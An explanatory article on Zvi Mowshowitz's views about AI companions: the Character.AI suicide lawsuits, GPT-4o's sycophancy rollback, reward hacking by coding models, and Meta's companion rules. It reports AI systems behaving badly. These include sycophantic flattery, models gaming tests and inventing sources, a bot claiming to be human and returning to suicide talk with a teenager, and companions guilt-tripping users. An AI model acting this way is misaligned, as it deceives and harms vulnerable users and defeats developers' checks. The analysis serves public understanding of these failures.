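# Zvi Mowshowitz on AI companions, Character.AI and AI psychosis

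## Mowshowitz's newsletter and the Character.AI cases, 2024 to 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. His newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers developments in artificial intelligence each week. His main concern is that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and kill everyone. Since 2024 he has also written at length about more immediate harm to people who become intensely attached to chatbots or whose delusions or suicidal thoughts a chatbot reinforces. He thinks the two are connected. A company that trains an AI system to win its users' approval gets a system that pleases them at their own expense, and Mowshowitz regards this as an early failure of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users would want on reflection.

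Mowshowitz's typical weekly post runs to many thousands of words under about two dozen headings. He quotes news stories, papers and social media posts at length and adds his own comment below, often a single dry line. *AI #87* (October 2024) includes sections called "Aligning a Smarter Than Human Intelligence is Difficult" and "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone", along with software news and a long discussion of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Readers need to distinguish his views from those he quotes. In the Character.AI discussion, he reproduced a commenter's proposal to put AI behind a paywall, partly to keep children out, without endorsing or rejecting it.

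### How a companion chatbot works

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The text includes novels, interviews, quarrels and love letters, so a model that predicts it well must be able to imitate many kinds of speaker.

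Post-training then narrows the range. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the chatbot to increase the second model's score, called the reward signal. Answers that people rate highly become more frequent, whether people liked them for being true or pleasant. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant.

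A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or fictional character, rather than mainly as a tool. It replaces the Assistant with another persona. According to *Character.AI*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for children, the main purpose of such products is to meet users' social needs. The chatbots talk about feelings and opinions in the first person and maintain a "relationship" from one conversation to the next.

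Users write most of the personas on Character.AI. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, explains that anyone can create a character for others to talk to, that users can choose facts for it always to remember, and that it stays in character. Mowshowitz noted that creators can write instructions of up to 32,000 characters. These guide the model, but it doesn't always follow them. He was amused by tests in the legal complaint where a character described as never telling stories told one at the first request. A companion is also always available. Unlike a human friend, it doesn't sleep or eventually lose patience, and it keeps answering for as long as the user keeps typing.

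### Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars by March 2023, although it had no revenue. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a deal that Fortune (2026) puts at $2.7 billion.

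Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long, intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Her central allegation, as Common Sense Media (2024) summarised it on the day the case became news, was that they knowingly designed a predatory chatbot and marketed it to children, causing her son's death. Her complaint describes bots programmed to deny convincingly that they are AI, and sexual conversations with a minor. According to the complaint, her son's depression and trouble at school began after he started using the app.

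Mowshowitz read the complaint within days. He found it badly written, called much of it "obvious nonsense", and ridiculed the theory that the company had set out to take children's data so that Google would buy up its staff. He also rejected the claim that even the most sophisticated children could hardly tell such a bot from a person. One character, a "mental health helper", told users it was a real person, but he thought those children would see through it, perhaps with the help of the on-screen disclaimer. He later took a different view of labels, writing of Meta's chatbots in August 2025 that an "AI" marker at the top of the chat was "not enough" for children and the elderly.

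Mowshowitz was inclined to excuse the company for how the bot responded to suicidal talk. He thought it had at least sometimes tried to talk Setzer out of suicide, and that in their last exchange it had misunderstood a metaphor, "a very easy mistake to make". He wanted a chatbot to argue against suicide and direct the user to other help, without reporting the user and ideally without breaking character too much. He wrote that he would want the same from a friend, unless the friend thought the danger was imminent. He feared that institutions would instead have bots shut down or report such conversations, because they cared more about avoiding blame for a particular death than about preventing suicide.

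That argument depends mostly on the exception for imminent danger. A friend who knows someone well may notice when they begin to mean a figure of speech literally. The bot did not notice, and a rule against reporting leaves nobody else in a position to do so. Mowshowitz's lenient verdict is also hard to reconcile with his concession that transcripts in the complaint appeared to show the bot returning to the subject of suicide, asking Setzer whether he had a plan, and dismissing a reason he gave for holding back.

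He was firmer about the sexual content, calling the product "overly sexualized given it was talking to a minor" and noting that Setzer had not been trying to bypass any filter. Mowshowitz wanted defences against this, but it was not his main worry, since a 14-year-old will often encounter far more on the open internet.

The time spent on the app troubled Mowshowitz more. Garcia alleges that her son used it for hours a day, lost sleep over it and fought attempts to cut off his access. Mowshowitz asked why people, especially children, keep coming back for so long, and whether the erotica really explained it. He also asked how this differed from earlier panics over the game World of Warcraft or the singer Marilyn Manson, which "also went wrong sometimes, in remarkably similar ways". The comparison is a fair warning against haste, but unlike a record, a companion answers an individual user, in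 a persona the user chose, and carries details into the next conversation. In 2024 Mowshowitz could not offer a mechanism that explained why these products attract people so strongly. The following year he found one in the way OpenAI had trained its model GPT-4o.

Mowshowitz thought a good deal of the responsibility lay with Setzer's depression and the little psychological help he got once things went badly. Garcia says the app caused the depression. The order of events gives her claim some support but cannot settle it, because a teenager who is becoming unhappy for other reasons may also retreat into a chatbot. Mowshowitz ended up between the two positions. He wrote that the first news reports had concentrated on the wrong things, but after reading the complaint he found that "a lot did indeed go very wrong". He expected more such cases and noted that similar incidents have led to many draconian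 laws.

### From the first ruling to the bankruptcy

Later in 2024, the parents of two other children sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had groomed them, exposed them to sexual and violent material and encouraged them to harm themselves (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In September 2025, the family of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, filed a wrongful-death suit. According to Slashdot's *Another Lawsuit Blames an AI Company of Complicity In a Teenager's Suicide*, she began confiding in a chatbot after feeling isolated by her friends, and her parents allege that it fostered dependency without directing her to real help.

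Between those two filings, in May 2025, Garcia won the most important ruling in the litigation. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of her case. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let claims against Google go forward. She did not decide what had caused Setzer's death, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The ruling gave legal weight to the kind of question Mowshowitz had asked about hours of use, which concerns a product's design more than the content of any one message.

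Mowshowitz's judgement of Character.AI hardened in the summer of 2025. In August he considered why it had drawn much more anger than the many pornographic chatbot sites. He argued that adults are free to seek out those sites, and that most of the sites are behind a paywall. In his view, Character.AI was the most popular service of its kind, was marketed most to children, did the least to keep them out of trouble, and was the one linked to stories of real harm. He gave no figures for these claims, and the comparison with rival services is his impression. Common Sense Media's assessment supports part of this view. Its reviewers credited the platform with some guardrails for teenagers but still advised that nobody under 18 should use it.

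On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce new age checks, Fortune (2025) reported. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, said in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that he had not seen another company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. The change addressed the fault Mowshowitz had named in August, but how far it corrected it depends on whether the age checks can identify a 14-year-old who claims to be 18.

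In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the families' suits, Fortune reported, which ended Garcia's case before a jury could weigh her evidence. The same week, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its founders in state court, alleging unfair, deceptive and dangerous practices by a company that presented its chatbot as harmless entertainment. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the marketing. Pennsylvania brought its own action under the state's medical licensing law, which lets a court forbid unlicensed practice without proof that any individual was injured. On that theory, a bot that poses as a health professional is a legal problem even if most users see through it, so Mowshowitz's reply about sophisticated children would not be a defence.

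With the families' cases settled, Garcia's complaint remains a main source for what happened to her son. *Move fast and break people* (Bakir and McStay, 2025), a study of the ethics of companion apps, is based on her lawsuit and an assessment of the platform's design.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, the date given in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs.

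Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app at auction with a bid of $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general objected over the chat histories of roughly 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million belonging to minors. The company replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or data would pass to the buyer. The court scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. None of this supports the scheme that Mowshowitz ridiculed in 2024, in which the company gathered children's data to attract Google, though the chat histories did become a contested asset.

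### Laws on minors and companion chatbots

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, while the suits were pending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies it as the first enacted companion-chatbot law with protections designed for minors. The law requires operators to make disclosures and reduce risks, and it lets injured users sue. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. A follow-up bill, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee has analysed, would require operators to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors.

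The federal GUARD Act would go much further. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would ban companies from offering minors AI companions that simulate relationships or emotional interaction. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose bots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. At the end of June, the full Senate had not yet voted on it. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls the bill a ban that tramples free speech and takes the decision away from parents. It also argues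 that companions can serve minors well as tutors, coaches or therapists.

*AI #87* predates both measures, so its implications for them have to be inferred. Protocols for responding to suicidal users are close to what Mowshowitz asked for in 2024. An annual public report on those protocols could still encourage the blame avoidance he complained of, if operators found they could get the safest figures by having bots end the conversation at the first mention of suicide. A ban on simulated relationships looks more like the remedies in Garcia's complaint, most of which he summed up as making the product "worse and less like talking to a human".

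Mowshowitz has been more favorable to age limits themselves. He faulted Character.AI for failing to keep children out, and in August 2025 he wrote that sexual content bothers him much less where there is "even nominal effort at age gating". That supports checking ages before a bot turns sexual, but it is less helpful in deciding whether the law should keep a 16-year-old away from any chatbot designed to show empathy, the question on which Hawley and ITIF disagree.

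## GPT-4o's flattery as a training failure, from April 2025

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, supplied the mechanism that Mowshowitz lacked in 2024. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for most users. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. AI researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

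OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". His reference to more than one update suggests that the flattery had been growing before the final one.

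In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Mowshowitz called it "paper thin". He was more grateful for the detailed account that followed on 2 May and went through it point by point in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025), the central statement of his argument.

### How approval outweighed the main signal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. This was a sensible thing to want, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes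 favour the more agreeable reply. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.55 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.85. The total is the main score plus approval multiplied by a weight, w:

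- Frank reply: 0.8 + 0.55w
- Flattering reply: 0.6 + 0.85w

With w at 0.5, the frank reply scores higher, by 1.075 to 1.025. With w at 1, the flattering reply does, by 1.45 to 1.35. The totals are equal when 0.3w = 0.2, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds about 0.67, and each round of training then makes flattery more likely. The main signal still scores the frank reply 0.2 higher, but the flattering reply's 0.3w advantage is now larger.

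Besides adding the thumbs data, the update changed how the model used memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination. In the same arithmetic, two new signals could each favor the flattering reply by 0.12. Neither alone would cover the 0.2 margin, but together they would reverse the result.

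The combined model then had to pass OpenAI's checks before launch. It generally did well on the standard test sets and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at this stage, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

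The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, so a model trained towards users' approval would tend to do well on it.

### Mowshowitz's diagnosis and remedies

Mowshowitz regards the episode as a small, early case of the problem that worries him most. OpenAI had written down what it wanted, trained a model to do something else, and interpreted the results as success. He mainly concludes that a company may use binary feedback such as thumbs-up data to assess a model but should never use it as a reward, because approval ratings mislead when the reply that suits the typical user differs from the one with the best results on average. For example, mild flattery may please a thousand people and seriously harm one, and the thumbs data would show a thousand successes. He also thinks that a model rewarded often enough for flattery may develop "a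 generalized drive to do that sort of thing", which could be extremely hard to remove later. He noted that OpenAI's long list of improvements did not include a promise to stop training on thumbs data.

His distinction between using approval to assess a model and using it to train one is weaker than it looks. A company that builds several candidate models and releases the one users like best is still selecting for approval, even if approval was never part of the reward. Mowshowitz partly acknowledges this by naming A/B testing alongside thumbs data as a cause of sycophancy. His rule therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on approval, which his other remedies supply.

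Mowshowitz would give the expert testers a veto. If they collectively think something is off, the company would have to find out why and persuade them before launching. OpenAI moved some way towards this by pledging to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good. Mowshowitz welcomed the pledge but was stunned that the company had not already worked this way. However, he makes the testers' warning sound clearer than it was, writing that OpenAI ignored experts "who noticed and raised the alarm". In OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A veto would have stopped this update only if testers had used it over a vague unease, and using it that way would also delay some harmless updates. The AI newsletter Interconnects was sympathetic to OpenAI. It estimated that a release involves hundreds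 of signals, most of which looked strong, and wrote that relying on qualitative judgement against them "feels risky".

Mowshowitz also wants a test for everything in the Model Spec that a model might fail. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, and John Pressman, a writer on AI, suggested much the same. This remedy is the easiest to defend, because OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a fault and only had to measure it. Such tests would not catch faults that nobody had thought to write down. For those, Mowshowitz proposes a "massive brainstorm session" on what might go wrong next, though he doesn't expect even that to be enough for an AI far more intelligent than its testers.

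Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further in comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, arguing against using any reward signal from users. He said that a model trained to imitate good examples may at worst copy their surface without understanding their purpose, while a model trained by reward may find a shortcut to a high score. If the score comes from mathematics problems, the shortcut yields some technically correct but useless answers, which Shear thought tolerable. If it comes from users, the easiest shortcut is to exploit their psychology, and the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". Mowshowitz mostly agreed, though he himself asked only that companies be "very careful" with feedback other than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shear's rule would discard useful information, because users are often the only people who know whether an answer solved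 their problem. A company that followed it would have to rely on its own staff's idea of what is good for users.

Pressman doubted that outsiders could draw such lessons. He argued that OpenAI had explained why it should have caught the problem but had said little about how the problem arose. The company might have taken every reasonable precaution, which would be bad news, or it might have been careless. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He thought the evidence about the launch decision was good enough to condemn it as close to "a five alarm fire", but admitted that much less was known about the training. This limits his case against thumbs data. OpenAI never published the weights of its signals or the result of training the same model without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery that data caused.

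OpenAI has also said that it does not optimize ChatGPT for time spent, though its post-mortem lists usage patterns among what its A/B tests measure, along with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. Even if that is true, it does not answer Mowshowitz, because in his account optimizing for approval of single replies is enough to produce flattery.

### The parallel with models that cheat on tests

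In the same post Mowshowitz compared GPT-4o with models that had learned to cheat at programming. Developers often train a coding model by rewarding it when its program passes a set of automatic tests. The model can earn the reward without solving the task, by writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had become notorious for this. Commentators he cited thought the most likely explanation was that Anthropic had set tasks that were too hard and had not guarded against the trick. OpenAI had reportedly trained its o3 model, which invented sources, in an environment full of exploitable bugs.

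In both kinds of training, the developer rewards a measurable stand-in for what it wants, a passed test or a thumbs-up. Mowshowitz also claims that a model rewarded for cheating in training will generalize to "cheating in general". For coding models, he suggested that developers let the model say it doesn't know, keep extra tests hidden from it and look for programs that merely store the answers. If they discover a trick late, he thinks they must go back to a copy of the model saved before it learned the trick, however expensive that is.

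He expects this to get steadily harder. A more capable model finds more loopholes and hides them better, and developers train it on more tasks, which are also harder to check. Suppose a model trains in 1,000 separate environments, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a loophole the model can find. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a better model raises the chance for each environment to five in a thousand, the overall chance rises above 99%.

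The argument depends on the calculation's assumption that the developers' skill stays constant. If checking improves as fast as the models do, the risk need not rise. Mowshowitz reads Pressman as believing that developers who understand deeply enough what their training encourages could stay ahead, even near the limit of what AI can do. Mowshowitz agrees that such understanding would help a great deal but thinks it would eventually fail. He was more hopeful about the near term because OpenAI's mistakes had been crude enough to correct, and because flattery made the product less useful, which gave the company a commercial reason to try.

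### Later research on sycophancy

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested the argument's underlying premise, that people reward flattery. They first measured how common flattery was in 11 leading models. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also collected 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models' answers contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

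They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In the more realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. This supports Mowshowitz on the direction of the effect but casts doubt on his hope that commercial interest will correct it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it brings users back.

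The size of the effect is a reason for more caution. If approval in the business-plan example differed by only 9%, say 0.55 against 0.60, flattery would not win until w reached 4. A preference that small could dominate training only if approval were weighted heavily or if the main signal barely distinguished the two replies. The second condition is plausible for personal advice because, as the researchers point out, there is often no correct answer to check against. The experiments also measured intentions after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so they cannot show what months of flattery do to someone. Nor did the researchers train a model on the ratings they collected.

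Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often its own model flattered people in ordinary use. The company used a separate model to find about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic's explanation differs from OpenAI's. The company suspects that a model trained to be helpful and empathetic struggles to stay neutral when it hears one side of a story and the user then pushes back. If so, removing thumbs data from the reward would not remove sycophancy.

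Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations that imitated this pressure and trained its next models on them, with a copy of Claude grading the replies against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance, and it improved in other areas too. Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which older versions had flattered users, who had submitted them through the feedback button. Mowshowitz allows a similar use of feedback, to examine a model. The improvement is evidence against the claim that flattery must get worse as models improve, but it is not conclusive, because one Claude model graded another and Anthropic cannot separate the effect of this training from other changes between versions.

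### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The April rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o, which many users had grown attached to. OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025) found in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Some people missed its help with creative writing, and one user wrote of losing "my only friend overnight". Within days OpenAI gave the model back to subscribers paying $20 a month.

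Mowshowitz considered GPT-4o "pretty toxic" and said he would be glad to be rid of it. "In theory I wish OpenAI had stood their ground on this", he wrote in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), but he accepted that the company had little choice but to back down given the reaction. He blamed OpenAI for removing the model without warning users or letting them try the replacement first, and he found it worrying that the protests surprised the company. He also granted that GPT-5 struck many people as curt. When Altman promised to make it warmer, Mowshowitz expected the sycophancy to return. "The people demand the thing that is terrible", he wrote. Paying customers were now pushing OpenAI toward flattery, as the thumbs-up button had in his argument about training, and changing the reward signal would not stop them.

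In September OpenAI tried a compromise. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might pass individual messages to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, which would handle them with extra care. It would tell users which model was in use if they asked. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI was trying to do the right thing in the wrong way. In *AI #136* (2025) he objected that it was switching models silently and giving users no say. He wanted the switch to be clearly visible and, ideally, optional. Yet he observed that people mostly wanted GPT-4o for the very reasons that made it potentially unhealthy for them. An option to turn off the routing would therefore appeal most to the users it was meant to protect. Making the switch visible is the stronger half of his proposal because it doesn't have this drawback.

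OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company gave two weeks' notice and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026), which could still be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI said it had used the protesters' feedback to give later models more warmth and adjustable personalities. Mowshowitz's posts from August 2025 suggest he would approve of the retirement itself, and this time users had the warning he had found missing. However, the added warmth is what he had feared. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were already making their own substitutes.

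## Companions from Meta and xAI, May to August 2025

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI built companions deliberately, whereas OpenAI had not set out to make ChatGPT anyone's closest friend. In three posts about the Meta and xAI companions between May and August 2025, Mowshowitz shifted his argument from how a company trains a model to how it makes money from one.

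### Zuckerberg's AI friends

At the end of April 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15". He doubted that AI would replace in-person friendships, but thought it could help people who want more company. Many people already asked Meta's assistant how to handle a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss, and he expected it to become more compelling as it learned more about them. His figure for the number of friends is probably too low. Quartz guessed that it came from a 2023 Pew survey in which 40% of adults had three or fewer friends and 38% had five or more, which would put the typical American at about four.

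Mowshowitz replied in *Zuckerberg's Dystopian AI Vision*, where he called the plan "a microcosm of key parts of the alignment problem". He argued that lonely people have a real need, but Meta cannot easily observe whether a chatbot meets it, so it relies on the choices people make and builds a product that gets them to make those choices. He thought the resulting targets were "subtly wrong", because Meta assumed that any choice it could talk people into must be good for them, however much its own design had distorted the options. Meta also had a commercial incentive. Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) pointed out that the company's business depends on constantly increasing the time people spend with its products.

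Zuckerberg had defended the assumption in the interview, saying that people are smart and that when an outsider disapproves of something a user finds valuable, the user is usually right. Patel mostly agreed but wondered whether TikTok users would say they were happy with how long they spend on it. He worried about users "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want.

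That answer overlooks the difference between what people want in the moment and what they want on reflection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving the smoker a cigarette satisfies the first desire and frustrates the second. A company that judges its product by what people choose will count that as a success.

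Mowshowitz could imagine AI friends and therapists that help people flourish, and he thought Meta was capable of building them, but he didn't expect it to. Justin McLeod, the chief executive of the dating app Hinge, was more hostile in Fortune (2025), comparing AI friends to junk food that feels good in the moment but leaves people drained. McLeod has a commercial interest in the question, because Hinge sells introductions to other people.

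### What American teenagers do with companions

In July Common Sense Media published *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. The survey found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Mowshowitz called these "rather huge numbers" in *AI Companion Piece*, the second of his posts.

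The teenagers' uses of companions worried him less. Only 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use, while 46% regarded companions as a tool or program. Mike Solana, who runs the publication Pirate Wires, had just warned of a "hyperpornographic" future in which people abandon one another for AI partners. Mowshowitz replied that the problems in the survey were "much more PG-rated", and that he worried far more about the rest of the companion experience than about sex. The 8% of all the teenagers surveyed equals about 11% among those who had tried a companion. Some may not have wanted to admit romantic use, but the true share would have to be several times higher to support Solana's claim.

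Mowshowitz also pointed out that Common Sense Media exaggerated its results when it announced that 33% of users "prefer companions over real people for serious conversations". It had asked users whether they had ever chosen a companion over a person for something important, so a teenager who had done it once counted. In the full report, 17% had done so once or twice, 12% occasionally and 4% frequently.

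The 72% figure may also be too high. The survey's definition allowed teenagers to count ChatGPT if they used it as a companion, and Michael Robb, who co-wrote the report, told Education Week (2025) that some may have counted ordinary chatbots despite the definition. Mowshowitz had wondered why so many would use companions as tools when companions are "rather pathetic at this", and perhaps the reason is that many of the teenagers were thinking of ChatGPT.

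### Personalization, lock-in and persuasion

A companion that remembers its users can respond to their tastes and weaknesses. Miranda Bogen, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, warned about assistants that carry details from one part of life into another. The same system might draft someone's work emails, interpret their blood tests and later negotiate with their life insurer. Mowshowitz asked why that should be harmful, since a person's own negotiator ought to know what they value, and a human adviser would consider their health when discussing a career. He had little sympathy for the view that others should overrule users' preferences for their own good.

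Mowshowitz objects when the system stops working for the user. If it uses the same knowledge about users to increase the developer's revenue or the hours they spend, a better memory makes it better at exploiting them. He is therefore closer to Zuckerberg than the May post suggests. Both want users to decide, but they disagree about whether a company that profits from users' decisions will distort them.

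Users could respond by switching to another service. Mowshowitz thought this was easier than leaving a social network, where a person who leaves alone loses touch with everyone who stays. Someone who switches AI providers loses only their conversation history, and can take a list of stored memories with them. He saw more danger in a model that learns continuously from its user in ways nobody can inspect or copy. On balance, he expected society to "muddle through", because the harms would grow gradually and people could fix them once they became clear.

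The argument works better for an assistant than for a companion. The GPT-4o protests showed how strongly some users resist losing a particular model. Knox and colleagues describe users of the companion app Replika who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it. They also describe companions that made this worse by describing themselves as hurt. Starting afresh may also be less simple than Mowshowitz suggested. Bogen's team found that some systems that appeared to delete memories on request still stored the information and only suppressed it.

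In the same post, Mowshowitz agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before the delusions appeared. Mowshowitz expected damage to come first and defences "perhaps" later. He also noted that developers run almost all their tests on models without personalization, so they could miss a harm that arises only after months of conversation with one person.

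He opened the post with *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), a study in which 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model information about the participant increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalizing added more than one point. The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

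Mowshowitz reproduced a summary that credited post-training with 3.5 points. That is the gap between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, rather than an average effect. The researchers believed the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training. When the researchers themselves used a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, they gained 2.3 points with open models and about 0.6 with commercial ones.

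The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is the more troubling result for companions, because OpenAI made the model considerably more persuasive within eight months, whether or not it meant to. The small effect of personalization offers limited reassurance, since the models had participants' opinions, their reasons and, in some versions, basic demographic facts, but no long history with them. Mowshowitz guessed that the technique was still at an early stage, and Kobi Hackenburg, one of the lead researchers, agreed.

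### Meta's written rules

On 14 August, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) reported that an internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025) reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it. The document set the outer limit of acceptable output, which eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* noted was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

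In *AI Companion Conditions*, Mowshowitz called Meta's decisions about what to permit "way, way over any reasonable line". He allowed that any document of that length will contain passages that look bad in isolation, and that no company can make a chatbot accurate or well behaved every time. He still praised Meta for writing the rules down. He argued that thinking hard about a policy and recording it is virtuous even when the policy is horrible, and that critics should "only punish the horrible policy itself", because otherwise companies will learn to leave their rules unwritten. He wished he could read xAI's equivalent. Willison also called the contents grim, but valued such documents as some of the best evidence of how these systems are meant to behave.

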